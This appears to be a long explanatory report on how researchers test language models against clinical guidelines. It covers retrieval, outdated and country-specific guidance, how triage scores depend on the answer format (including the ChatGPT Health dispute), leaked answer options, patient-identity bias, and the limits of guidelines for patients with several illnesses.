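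Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, graded the answers without being told which ones were produced with retrieval. It flagged any answer that contained an invented detail or contradicted either the reference answer or established knowledge. With retrieval, the share of flagged answers fell from 42% to 4%, with a large drop for every model. Accuracy on a five-point scale rose by 0.64 on average. Mistral Small 3.2, the weakest model, improved from 3.40 to 4.34. GPT-5's rise from 4.18 to 4.48 could be due to chance.

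Google's weakest model, by contrast, gained only 1.6 percentage points from the full monographs it selected. Text length may explain the smaller gain, because the German system supplied five short passages instead of up to five whole documents.

Three surgeons also graded the mouth cancer answers, but they could tell which ones used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. Their grades are therefore weak evidence, and the same signs may have influenced the model judge's grades. A preference for long answers can't explain the improvement, though, because retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264.

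The German test makes retrieval look easier than it would be in a clinic. Its library held a single guideline, and only five of the 50 questions were patient vignettes. Most of the others asked for a fact or the strength of a recommendation, in words close to the guideline's own. An older study suggests that models with retrieval do worse on patient cases. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions from 13 US neurology guidelines, half about knowledge and half about invented patients. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 60% to 87%. With retrieval, the model got 92% of the knowledge questions right but only 82% of the patient cases. Masanneck and colleagues think the cases share fewer words with the guideline, which makes the right passage harder to find.

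### Nine physicians with and without AI advice

Nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience after training, worked through the 200 cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues used to calibrate the judge. For each case, one physician wrote a plan without AI, using ordinary reference works if they wished. The physician then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and merged four drafts, and could revise their own.

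The share of adherent plans rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The improvement was largest for cases that a specialist would normally handle:

| Setting | Cases | Physician alone | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |

After seeing the AI's plan, physicians improved their grade in 25.5% of cases and lowered it in 3.0%. They used the advice selectively. In a case of suspected underactive thyroid, the AI's plan called for lifelong hormone treatment before any blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected this but added a blood test from the AI's list that their first plan had left out. The AI's plan and the physician's first plan each had a minor deviation, and the revised plan had none.

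The researchers warn against reading 50.5% as a measure of poor care. More than half of the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. Doctors also write short notes about what to do next and spread tests over several visits, whereas a model can easily list every test in the textbook. The grading penalizes a missing test more than an unnecessary one. The researchers also tuned the judge on AI-written plans, so its accuracy on doctors' notes is unknown. Only 2.0% of the physicians' unaided plans contained a major deviation.

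The rise to 70.0% is hard to interpret for similar reasons. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from having a second look. Many revisions added tests, treatments and referrals, which raises the score whether or not the patient needs them. The same judge graded the AI's own plans as adherent in 81.5% of the cases, so the physicians scored lower with the AI's advice than the AI did alone. They may have ignored good suggestions or left out steps they considered wasteful. The study was not designed to determine which, and Bergamaschi and colleagues say it does not test whether AI outperforms doctors.

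### When the guidance has changed

Medical guidance changes quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the US monographs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash found changes that would affect care in 140 of them. That is about 40% of the US set.

The researchers used these changes to build 630 cases in which the old and new editions lead to different decisions. One case describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The older guidance recommended drugs for such a patient at a risk of 10% or more, so he would have started with lifestyle changes alone. The newer threshold is 7.5%, so he should now have a drug as well.

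Without web search or a monograph, the seven models averaged 70.9% on these cases and often gave the superseded advice. Web search added 4.6 points, and the revised monograph added 15.0. With the superseded monograph in the prompt, every model did worse than it had with no added text. The models tended to follow the document they were given, whether or not it was current. This is useful to a hospital that wants its own rules followed, but a good model can give worse answers if the hospital doesn't keep its documents up to date.

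A library may also contain both old and new advice. Masanneck and colleagues found retrieval systems that merged an older source with a current guideline and produced contradictory recommendations. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a simpler version of this problem. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. The model receives the earlier recommendation and supporting evidence from the updated guideline, with no patient case, and has to write the new recommendation.

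GPT-5 then judges whether the answer recognizes the change, whether it is clinically correct, and whether it fully incorporates every important part of the revision. Suppose that a revision adds ten days of zinc to the advice on rehydration salts. A model that writes "give salts and zinc" has recognized the change but has lost the ten days. These are the results for the best model and for a small open one, in percent:

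| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |

An answer can be incomplete and still clinically correct. Two surgeons reviewed 300 responses and found 144 that did not fully incorporate the revision, and they judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The prompt also asked for a concise recommendation, which may have encouraged the models to omit details that the grader looked for. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 91.6% for clinical correctness is probably the better guide to how often its answers would mislead a doctor.

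Zeng and colleagues examined which kinds of guideline revision most often lead a model to give outdated advice, but only for Qwen3-4B. The model gave outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers overall. The rate was 10.7% when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when the guideline had extended a recommendation to more patients, 9.2% when it had restricted one to fewer, and 3.0% when it had added something new. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as text length, changes to procedures also led to outdated advice more often than additions did.

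A likely reason is that most of the old wording remains valid in such revisions. A panel may change only "should" to "may", or lower an age limit by five years, and the rest of the sentence still looks right. When a panel adds a new recommendation, there is little old advice for the model to keep. Most vignette tests score only the recommended action, so they would miss a model writing "should" where the revised guideline says "may".

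Qwen3-4B also did poorly when one recommendation replaced another. It recognized 94.5% of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. But the differences in full incorporation across revision types could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3% but barely changed full incorporation (58.5% to 59.3%). A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest it would still make some.

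### When countries disagree

Two current guidelines can also give opposite advice. The US edition of BMJ Best Practice recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The International edition, which follows British guidance here, doesn't routinely recommend a statin until the risk reaches 10%.

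Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases around such differences. In each pair, the patient was in the United States in one version and abroad in the other, and the prompt named the country. With no guidance in the prompt, the seven models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions on average. Some answers to the foreign versions used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, but still applied US thresholds.

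Web search raised average adherence for the foreign versions by 4.2 points and left the US versions almost unchanged. Giving the model the guideline edition that matched the case's country raised the foreign average by 18.9 points and cut the gap between US and foreign versions to 5.4 points. Even so, average adherence was only 82.4% for the US cases and 77.0% for the others. Giving the model the wrong country's edition sharply lowered both averages. "International" here mostly means British and European practice, so these figures are weak evidence about poorer countries, where tests and drugs needed to follow either edition may not be available.

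A small study of brain and spine imaging found the same preference for US guidelines in models from three countries. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 vignettes on which a US guideline and a guideline from elsewhere disagree about which scan to order, or when. In spring 2025 they tested GPT-o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China on these vignettes. When the prompt named no guideline, each model's answers matched the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. With the vignettes in French, the number fell slightly, to between 24 and 26.

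A preference for US advice isn't a mistake when nobody has said where the patient is. The more telling result came when the prompt named the guideline to follow. This table gives the number of correct answers out of 30:

| Guideline and help | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guideline, name only | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| US guideline, with web search | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| US guideline, with its full text | 30 | 28 | 28 |
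| Non-US guideline, name only | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-US guideline, with its full text | 27 | 24 | 26 |

So a model that names the French guideline in its answer may still give advice that follows the American one. Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the dominance of US and English-language texts in the training data, which would explain why the French and Chinese models behaved like the American one. The models are now old, and the researchers chose cases on which guidelines conflict, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary imaging requests. But Google's 2026 results show the same bias toward American guidelines in much newer models. In both studies, giving the model the full text of the right guideline helped more than a web search.

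### What one kind of test says about the other

A closed-book score gives a rough idea of how models will rank once they have the guideline. The seven Gemini models ranked in the same order with and without the correct excerpt, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.1% and 74.8% without the excerpt, and 88.4% and 93.0% with it. A buyer who saw only the closed-book scores would have missed a real difference in how well the two models use a text. Models from different companies may differ more than these seven do.

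Retrieving the wrong document can also make a model do worse than it does closed-book, as happened to every Gemini model when it was given outdated and foreign editions of the guideline.

In the other direction, a high score with the correct text in the prompt shows that a model can apply guidance that someone else has found. For a complete system, the result also depends on how often it finds that guidance:

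adherence = r × A + (1 − r) × B,

where r is the share of cases in which the system retrieves the right text, A is adherence in those cases and B is adherence in the rest. Suppose r is 80%, A is 96% and B is 75%. The system would then reach 91.8%. If the failed searches returned superseded guidance and B dropped to 50%, it would reach 86.8%, with the same model and the same search success. B has to come from the cases in which retrieval fails, since a closed-book average over all cases may be too high or too low for them.

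A score for a complete system applies only to that combination of model, search method and library. At the rate BMJ revised its monographs, the reference answers used for scoring could be out of date for many conditions within a year. The score is also weak evidence of what the model would advise when the library has nothing on the patient's condition, and a closed-book test is better for that purpose.

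## How much does the result depend on how the question is put?

The answer format can change a model's result on a single case from 0% to 100%. The best-documented example comes from a dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health question service for the public, launched in January 2026. A widely reported test found that it failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. Other researchers then gave the same vignettes to six other models, and the failure rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the wording of the case and the answer format.

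### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the service within four days of its launch. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gives only symptoms and history, while the other adds measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each vignette, the model had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

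- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians independently set the correct levels from professional society guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half of the 60 vignettes have one correct level, and for the other half either of two neighboring levels counts as correct.

The researchers ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions combined four factors: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first.

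### Four vignettes behind the headline

Only four vignettes had D as their sole correct answer, and the 52% figure comes entirely from them. They cover two diagnoses. One is an asthma attack, and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues break the errors down as follows:

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
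| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The under-triage rate would have been 88% if the test had used only the asthma vignettes, and 16% if it had used only ketoacidosis. During peer review, the team added four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six diagnoses, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. This rate also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, so it isn't a general error rate.

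Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. That is plausible, but 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma cases, so the problem could also be specific to asthma. The 16 conditions do little to settle this because, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, they barely changed the model's answers. The 960 responses therefore amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

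For another 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg, both C and D were accepted as correct, so neither could count as a missed emergency. ChatGPT Health gave one of those two answers in 99.5% of its responses to these vignettes.

The model recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of the responses where staying at home was the only correct answer. One of the four scenarios behind that figure involves a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, probably from hemorrhoids. The model advised seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses to this scenario, and a cautious physician might well do the same.

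### OpenAI's objection and the researchers' reply

Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a reply on X from a member of OpenAI's health team, who objected that the prompt had stopped the model from asking questions and that about 85% of the missed emergencies came from one scenario. When OpenAI reran the released cases and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in more than 80% of the apparently worrying ones. That figure doesn't show whether the model would have given the right advice once the patient replied. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

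A reviewer raised a similar objection before publication and suggested open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring the model to answer with a letter makes results reproducible and leaves less to the grader's interpretation. They acknowledged that an open-ended answer might contain more hedged advice, and that they had not tried other wordings of the prompt.

They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because their vignettes are complete and well organized and the model was unlikely to do better with real patients' messages. Their own results cast some doubt on this. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses when it had the laboratory results and in none when it had only the symptoms. Across all four emergency vignettes, it under-triaged in 56.2% of responses with measurements and 46.9% without, although that difference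 could be due to chance. Real patients can also answer questions, which the test did not allow.

### A letter or free text

Two studies in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the format mattered. In the first, the researchers used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. They gave each scenario to five models, once with exam-style instructions and once as an ordinary patient message that the model could answer freely. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam instructions and 70.1% with the patient messages.

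They then took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. Each model answered 25 times in each format. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

With a forced letter, this case appears to reveal a dangerous weakness in three of the models. With free text, all five are perfect.

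In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded from such results that natural conversation rescues a model's triage. Their second study led them to withdraw that general claim. They took the 60 original vignettes, in the version without any of the four added changes, and had a language model rewrite each one as a patient's message containing the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had altered the content or the urgency. Six models then answered in four formats. The second column below counts answers within the accepted range, and the last column covers only the four emergency vignettes, both in percent:

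| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

This time, free-text answers scored lower than letter answers. The gap was clear with the patient's wording (p = 0.0001), but with the original wording it could be due to chance. The statistical tests treat different models' answers to the same vignette as independent, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look.

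The first study changed several things at once, which helps explain why the direction reversed. Its free-text condition removed both the answer format and the system prompt (the general instructions a model receives before the user's message), and some of its messages left out measurements that the exam version included.

The format also affected which model scored highest. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 85.8%. When the researchers removed the answer instructions and kept the wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7%. In another trial, they told the models to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%. Each model answered only once in that trial, but a drop this large is a reason not to rank models by a single prompt.

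### "Be seen today" on a four-level scale

Much of the under-triage in free text arose when model judges converted the answers back into letters. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", since C allows up to two days and D means now.

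The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often scored "be seen today" as C. They scored only three or six of the 12 answers as D, depending on the judge. When the models had to choose a letter themselves for the same message, they chose D all 12 times.

A conditional plan doesn't correspond to a single lettered answer. One such plan sends patients to the emergency department if their ketones are high or they can't check them, and to a doctor that day if their readings are normal. About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with scripted patient replies, so that graders can score the advice at the end of the conversation.

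For the four emergencies with the patient's wording and free text, every under-triage label was a C. The models never told these patients to wait for weeks or stay at home. This doesn't show that the advice was equally urgent in both formats. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the study can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

In the asthma case without measurements, by contrast, the models usually chose C even when they had to give a letter. With the original prompt, only four of 12 answers were D. In the version with measurements, the patient has low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together suggest that breathing may soon fail. The version without them keeps D as the correct answer, although the patient can still speak in full sentences.

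The physician who audited a sample of the answers did not consider D the only defensible choice. The physician's preferred level fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of the 15 answers that needed a second review. The physician was one of the paper's authors, and the sample deliberately included difficult cases. Even so, some of the measured error is probably disagreement between physicians about the right answer.

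### What the replications leave unsettled

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. They tested six other models instead. With exactly the same prompt, those models sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department all 12 times, while ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16 responses. The forced letter therefore cannot account for all of the service's errors. The original study's log lists GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, as the one behind the service, so the choice of model or the way OpenAI had set it up may have contributed to the errors.

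The second study also used only one of the 16 conditions. Under that condition, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, and the researchers treat that rate as the proper comparison for their own results. But the rate makes the service look better than it was, because this was the only condition of the 16 in which it chose D for the asthma patient without measurements.

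The first study did test two models on all 16 conditions for two of the emergency vignettes. GPT-5.2 always recommended emergency care. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight conditions without the reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found a weaker effect in ChatGPT Health. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of all changes in those vignettes were toward less urgent care.

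The original study also recorded whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, a result that doesn't depend on the four-level scale. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no laboratory results, and in none when it included normal results. The team then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. No grader had to convert prose into a letter to record the banner, though the exam-style prompt may have influenced whether it appeared.

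### Looking for the effect inside the models

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open-weight models as they processed the same 60 vignettes. Companies publish the parameters of open-weight models, so researchers can record what happens inside them at each step.

The effect of format again went in different directions. With the patient's wording, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the smallest model's errors came from how the levels were assigned to letters. It often chose B when the answer was C, and assigning the levels to different letters raised its accuracy to 69.8%.

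The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the accepted answer included the emergency department. They measured the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results while the model was reading the vignette and just before it answered:

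| Model | Reading the vignette | Before a letter | Before free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Signs of urgency were easy to detect in the models' internal activity while they read the case, but weaker just before they answered. When the answer had to be a letter, internal features that respond to medical content were inactive at that point, and features linked to the answer instructions dominated. The researchers conclude that the format mainly affects how a model selects its answer, rather than how it reads the case.

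Part of this result was inevitable because the models process text from left to right. The request for a letter came after the vignette, so it could not change how they had processed the case. The signal was also about as weak before a free-text answer as before a letter, so its weakening can't by itself explain the difference between the formats. In Gemma 3 4B, suppressing or adjusting the features linked to the format changed no more than two of the 60 answers. The study found where the models' internal activity differs between the two formats, but it did not find what causes the different answers.

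### Clues in the answer options

A list of options can also help a model by giving away part of the answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took MedQA exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. All six models did worse, as these percentages of correct answers show:

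| Model | Original options | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 |

A question about the boy with diarrhea might offer an antibiotic, loperamide, intravenous fluids and rehydration salts as answers. A model can choose the salts because they look better than the other three. If "None of the other answers" replaces the salts, the model has to reject all three remaining treatments to answer correctly.

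The drops show that the original scores depended heavily on the answer options. Bedi and colleagues also argue that a model that truly reasoned through the cases would do equally well on both versions, but that claim is too strong, since rejecting every treatment on a list can be harder than recognizing a good one. No doctors took the modified test, so it is unclear how much a competent person's score would drop.

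The two medically specialized models lost the most, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. Newer models may therefore lose less, but there is little evidence on them. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) recommends this test as a next step but does not run it. A model released in July 2026 was among those that did much worse when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options altogether.

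*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about medical images and varied the wrong options. Given only the text, GPT-5 scored 37.7%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, the level of random guessing among five options. With the image included, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected, since irrelevant options should make a question easier. The fall without the image suggests GPT-5 had been guessing partly from the original combination of options.

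Multiple-choice questions can be easy even on a made-up subject if the options contain enough clues. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each expanded the outline into a textbook and wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in all. The tested models did not see the textbooks and could not get the answers from real medical knowledge.

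The models averaged 63.8%, while two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Further analysis found that the models often relied on superficial clues and test-taking strategies, or gave invented justifications for their answers.

Griot and colleagues' method may exaggerate the problem. Language models wrote the questions, and other language models may tend to pick the same kinds of invented answers. Physicians writing real exam questions might leave fewer such clues. The study still shows that a score well above chance need not reflect medical knowledge. The tested models were no newer than early 2025, and the 2026 results from Nananukul and Kejriwal concern real medicine. Neither study shows how current models would do on questions about the invented organ.

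### Questions the model may have seen before

Public exam questions and vignettes can end up in a model's training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of deriving it. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect evidence by giving each model only the answer options and prompting it to reconstruct the missing question. They used a model to judge whether the result matched the original.

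The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. This suggests that they had seen some of the questions before, but distinctive answer options can also reveal what a question is about. Four antibiotics and a particular bacterium, for instance, would leave few possibilities. The models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could, which suggests that memory did not account for most of their correct answers.

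Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model has memorized a quarter of the questions and gets them all right, and is 90% accurate on the rest. Its overall score would be

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 90% = 92.5%,

only 2.5 points above its accuracy on new questions. However, the reconstruction test can miss exposure. A model might recognize a question and recall its answer without being able to reproduce the question from the options alone.

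The same concern applies to PrIME-LLM, a 2026 study whose vignettes were public and may have been in the training data of the models it tested. A good result could reflect memory of the cases as well as clinical reasoning. The ChatGPT Health vignettes are now public too, so tests of future models that use them will have the same problem. With new or unpublished cases, memory would be less likely to affect the result.

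### Changing only who the patient is

If two vignettes contain the same medical facts and differ only in the patient's described social identity, the model's advice should be the same unless there is a medical reason for it to differ. This kind of test can reveal bias even when physicians disagree about the correct answer, because it compares the model's answers with each other. Researchers still have to choose the social detail carefully. Homelessness, for example, might justify different advice if it leaves a father without clean water to prepare rehydration salts.

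Omar and colleagues found in 2025 that general-purpose language models made different medical decisions depending on how the patient's identity was described. Ramaswamy and colleagues later varied race and gender in their test of ChatGPT Health. In vignettes where C or D was the only correct level, the service under-triaged patients described as Black in 19 of 112 responses and other patients in 16 of 112. It also under-triaged women in 19 responses and men in 16.

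Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the service treats patients equally. For race, the estimated odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about half the odds of under-triage for Black patients to more than seven times the odds. Ramaswamy and colleagues warned the journal's reviewers against taking the result as evidence of equity.

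*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a larger experiment from October 2026, in which researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real emergency records from two US hospital systems. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models which patient to see first. In 221,556 tests, adding a single stigmatizing detail to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. The researchers knew what had happened to each patient, so they could tell that the change sometimes delayed the one who needed care sooner.

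## Is the guideline's answer always right for the patient?

A test of adherence treats the guideline's recommendation as the right answer for the patient in the vignette. It almost certainly is right for a child with simple diarrhea. But following every relevant guideline can harm an 80-year-old with five illnesses, and a doctor who departs from one guideline may be giving better care. A test that accepts only one action marks that doctor wrong, as it would a doctor who had forgotten the recommendation.

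### Why use guidelines at all?

The usual alternative to taking reference answers from a guideline is to ask a few physicians for their opinion. An individual doctor sees a limited number of patients with any one condition and never learns how they would have done on a different treatment. A guideline panel can draw on trials that compared the treatments directly. It also publishes its recommendations, so anyone can check a test's reference answers against the text.

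If doctors follow guidelines in only 55% to 60% of care, many patients are probably missing treatment that would help them. How many depends on why doctors depart from the guidelines. *Treatment of heart failure in Dutch general practice* reports that patients' age and other illnesses considerably influenced prescribing, and suggests that the real shortfall may be smaller than it looks because some patients cannot take the recommended drugs. Kaul and Khurshid cite evidence that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives, which is unlikely to be because they care less about those patients.

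### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined 76 guidelines published by the main European and American heart societies between 2013 and 2024. Of their 10,923 recommendations, 48.9% are Class I, the strongest class. Only 14.1% of all recommendations have level A evidence, meaning several randomized trials or a single large one. Another 46.0% have level C evidence, which Gomes and colleagues describe as expert opinion, although the European definition also covers small studies and patient registries.

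At least 3,803 of the 5,338 strong (Class I) recommendations, or 71%, rest on evidence weaker than level A. This minimum assumes that every level A recommendation is in Class I. Some fields have almost no trials to draw on. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* counts 208 recommendations in the European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy, with one at level A and 186 at level C.

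A recommendation with weak evidence can still be right. Nobody will run a trial that withholds electric shocks from patients in cardiac arrest, and panels have to advise on pregnant women even though few trials include them. But when a model's answer differs from a level C recommendation, it may reflect a different weighing of the same weak evidence, which is less serious than contradicting the results of several large trials. If a test gave equal credit for every cardiology recommendation, nearly half its points would come from level C recommendations.

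Gomes and colleagues also found that 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not state that the panel had searched the evidence systematically, while 27 of the 29 American ones did. The European panels may have searched well without saying so, but outsiders can't check how they chose their studies. That weakens one of the main reasons for preferring a guideline to a doctor's opinion.

### One patient, five guidelines

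Most guidelines deal with a single disease, but in 1999, 48% of Americans aged 65 or older on Medicare had at least three chronic conditions. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) worked out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

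They kept her treatment as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed, choosing generic drugs with few daily doses and using one drug for two conditions where possible. She would still take 12 drugs, in 19 doses at five times of day, costing $406 a month without insurance. The guidelines also recommended 14 other things for her to do, including exercise and changes to her diet.

Some of this advice works against the rest. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* points out that anti-inflammatory drugs for her arthritis can raise her blood pressure, and that hydrochlorothiazide for her blood pressure can raise her blood sugar. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise even if diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, but the diabetes guideline warns that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it. Boyd and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines for common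 chronic diseases, and none discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan on patients or the relatives who care for them.

Suppose a test has five vignettes, one for each of this woman's diseases. A model that recommends the guideline treatment every time would score 100%, but its five answers combined would form the 12-drug plan. No single vignette would reveal the problem, because none describes a patient with all five diseases.

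Panels have revised those guidelines since 2005, but newer ones conflict too. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They turned the recommendations into formal rules and used a logic program to find 37 pairs that gave incompatible advice about exactly the same patients, and 2,442 pairs that clashed only when a patient met the conditions of both. For example, one rule might recommend the drug to protect a patient's kidneys while another advises against it because the patient's blood pressure is low. The larger figure overstates the number of separate problems, since the same clash can recur in many pairs, and some combinations of conditions may be rare.

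But clashes do occur in real patients. *Therapeutic Conflicts in Emergency Department Patients with Multimorbidity* lists 23 cases, or 13.9% of the patients studied, in which a guideline recommended a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water) for someone with kidney failure.

A model may fail to detect such a conflict even when both recommendations are in its prompt. In Xie and Du's test, GPT-5 detected conflicts with an F1 score of only 0.298. Their own system scored 0.861, but it probably had an advantage because they built the test from its output, with corrections by experts.

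### Old advice and mistakes

Guidelines also fall behind the evidence, as BMJ's frequent revisions and the ChronoEvo benchmark showed. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, reports 30 substantive changes between the 2021 and 2025 versions of a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The revision began in February 2024 and came out in October 2025, so a doctor who departed from the published text in summer 2025 might have been following evidence that the panel was about to adopt.

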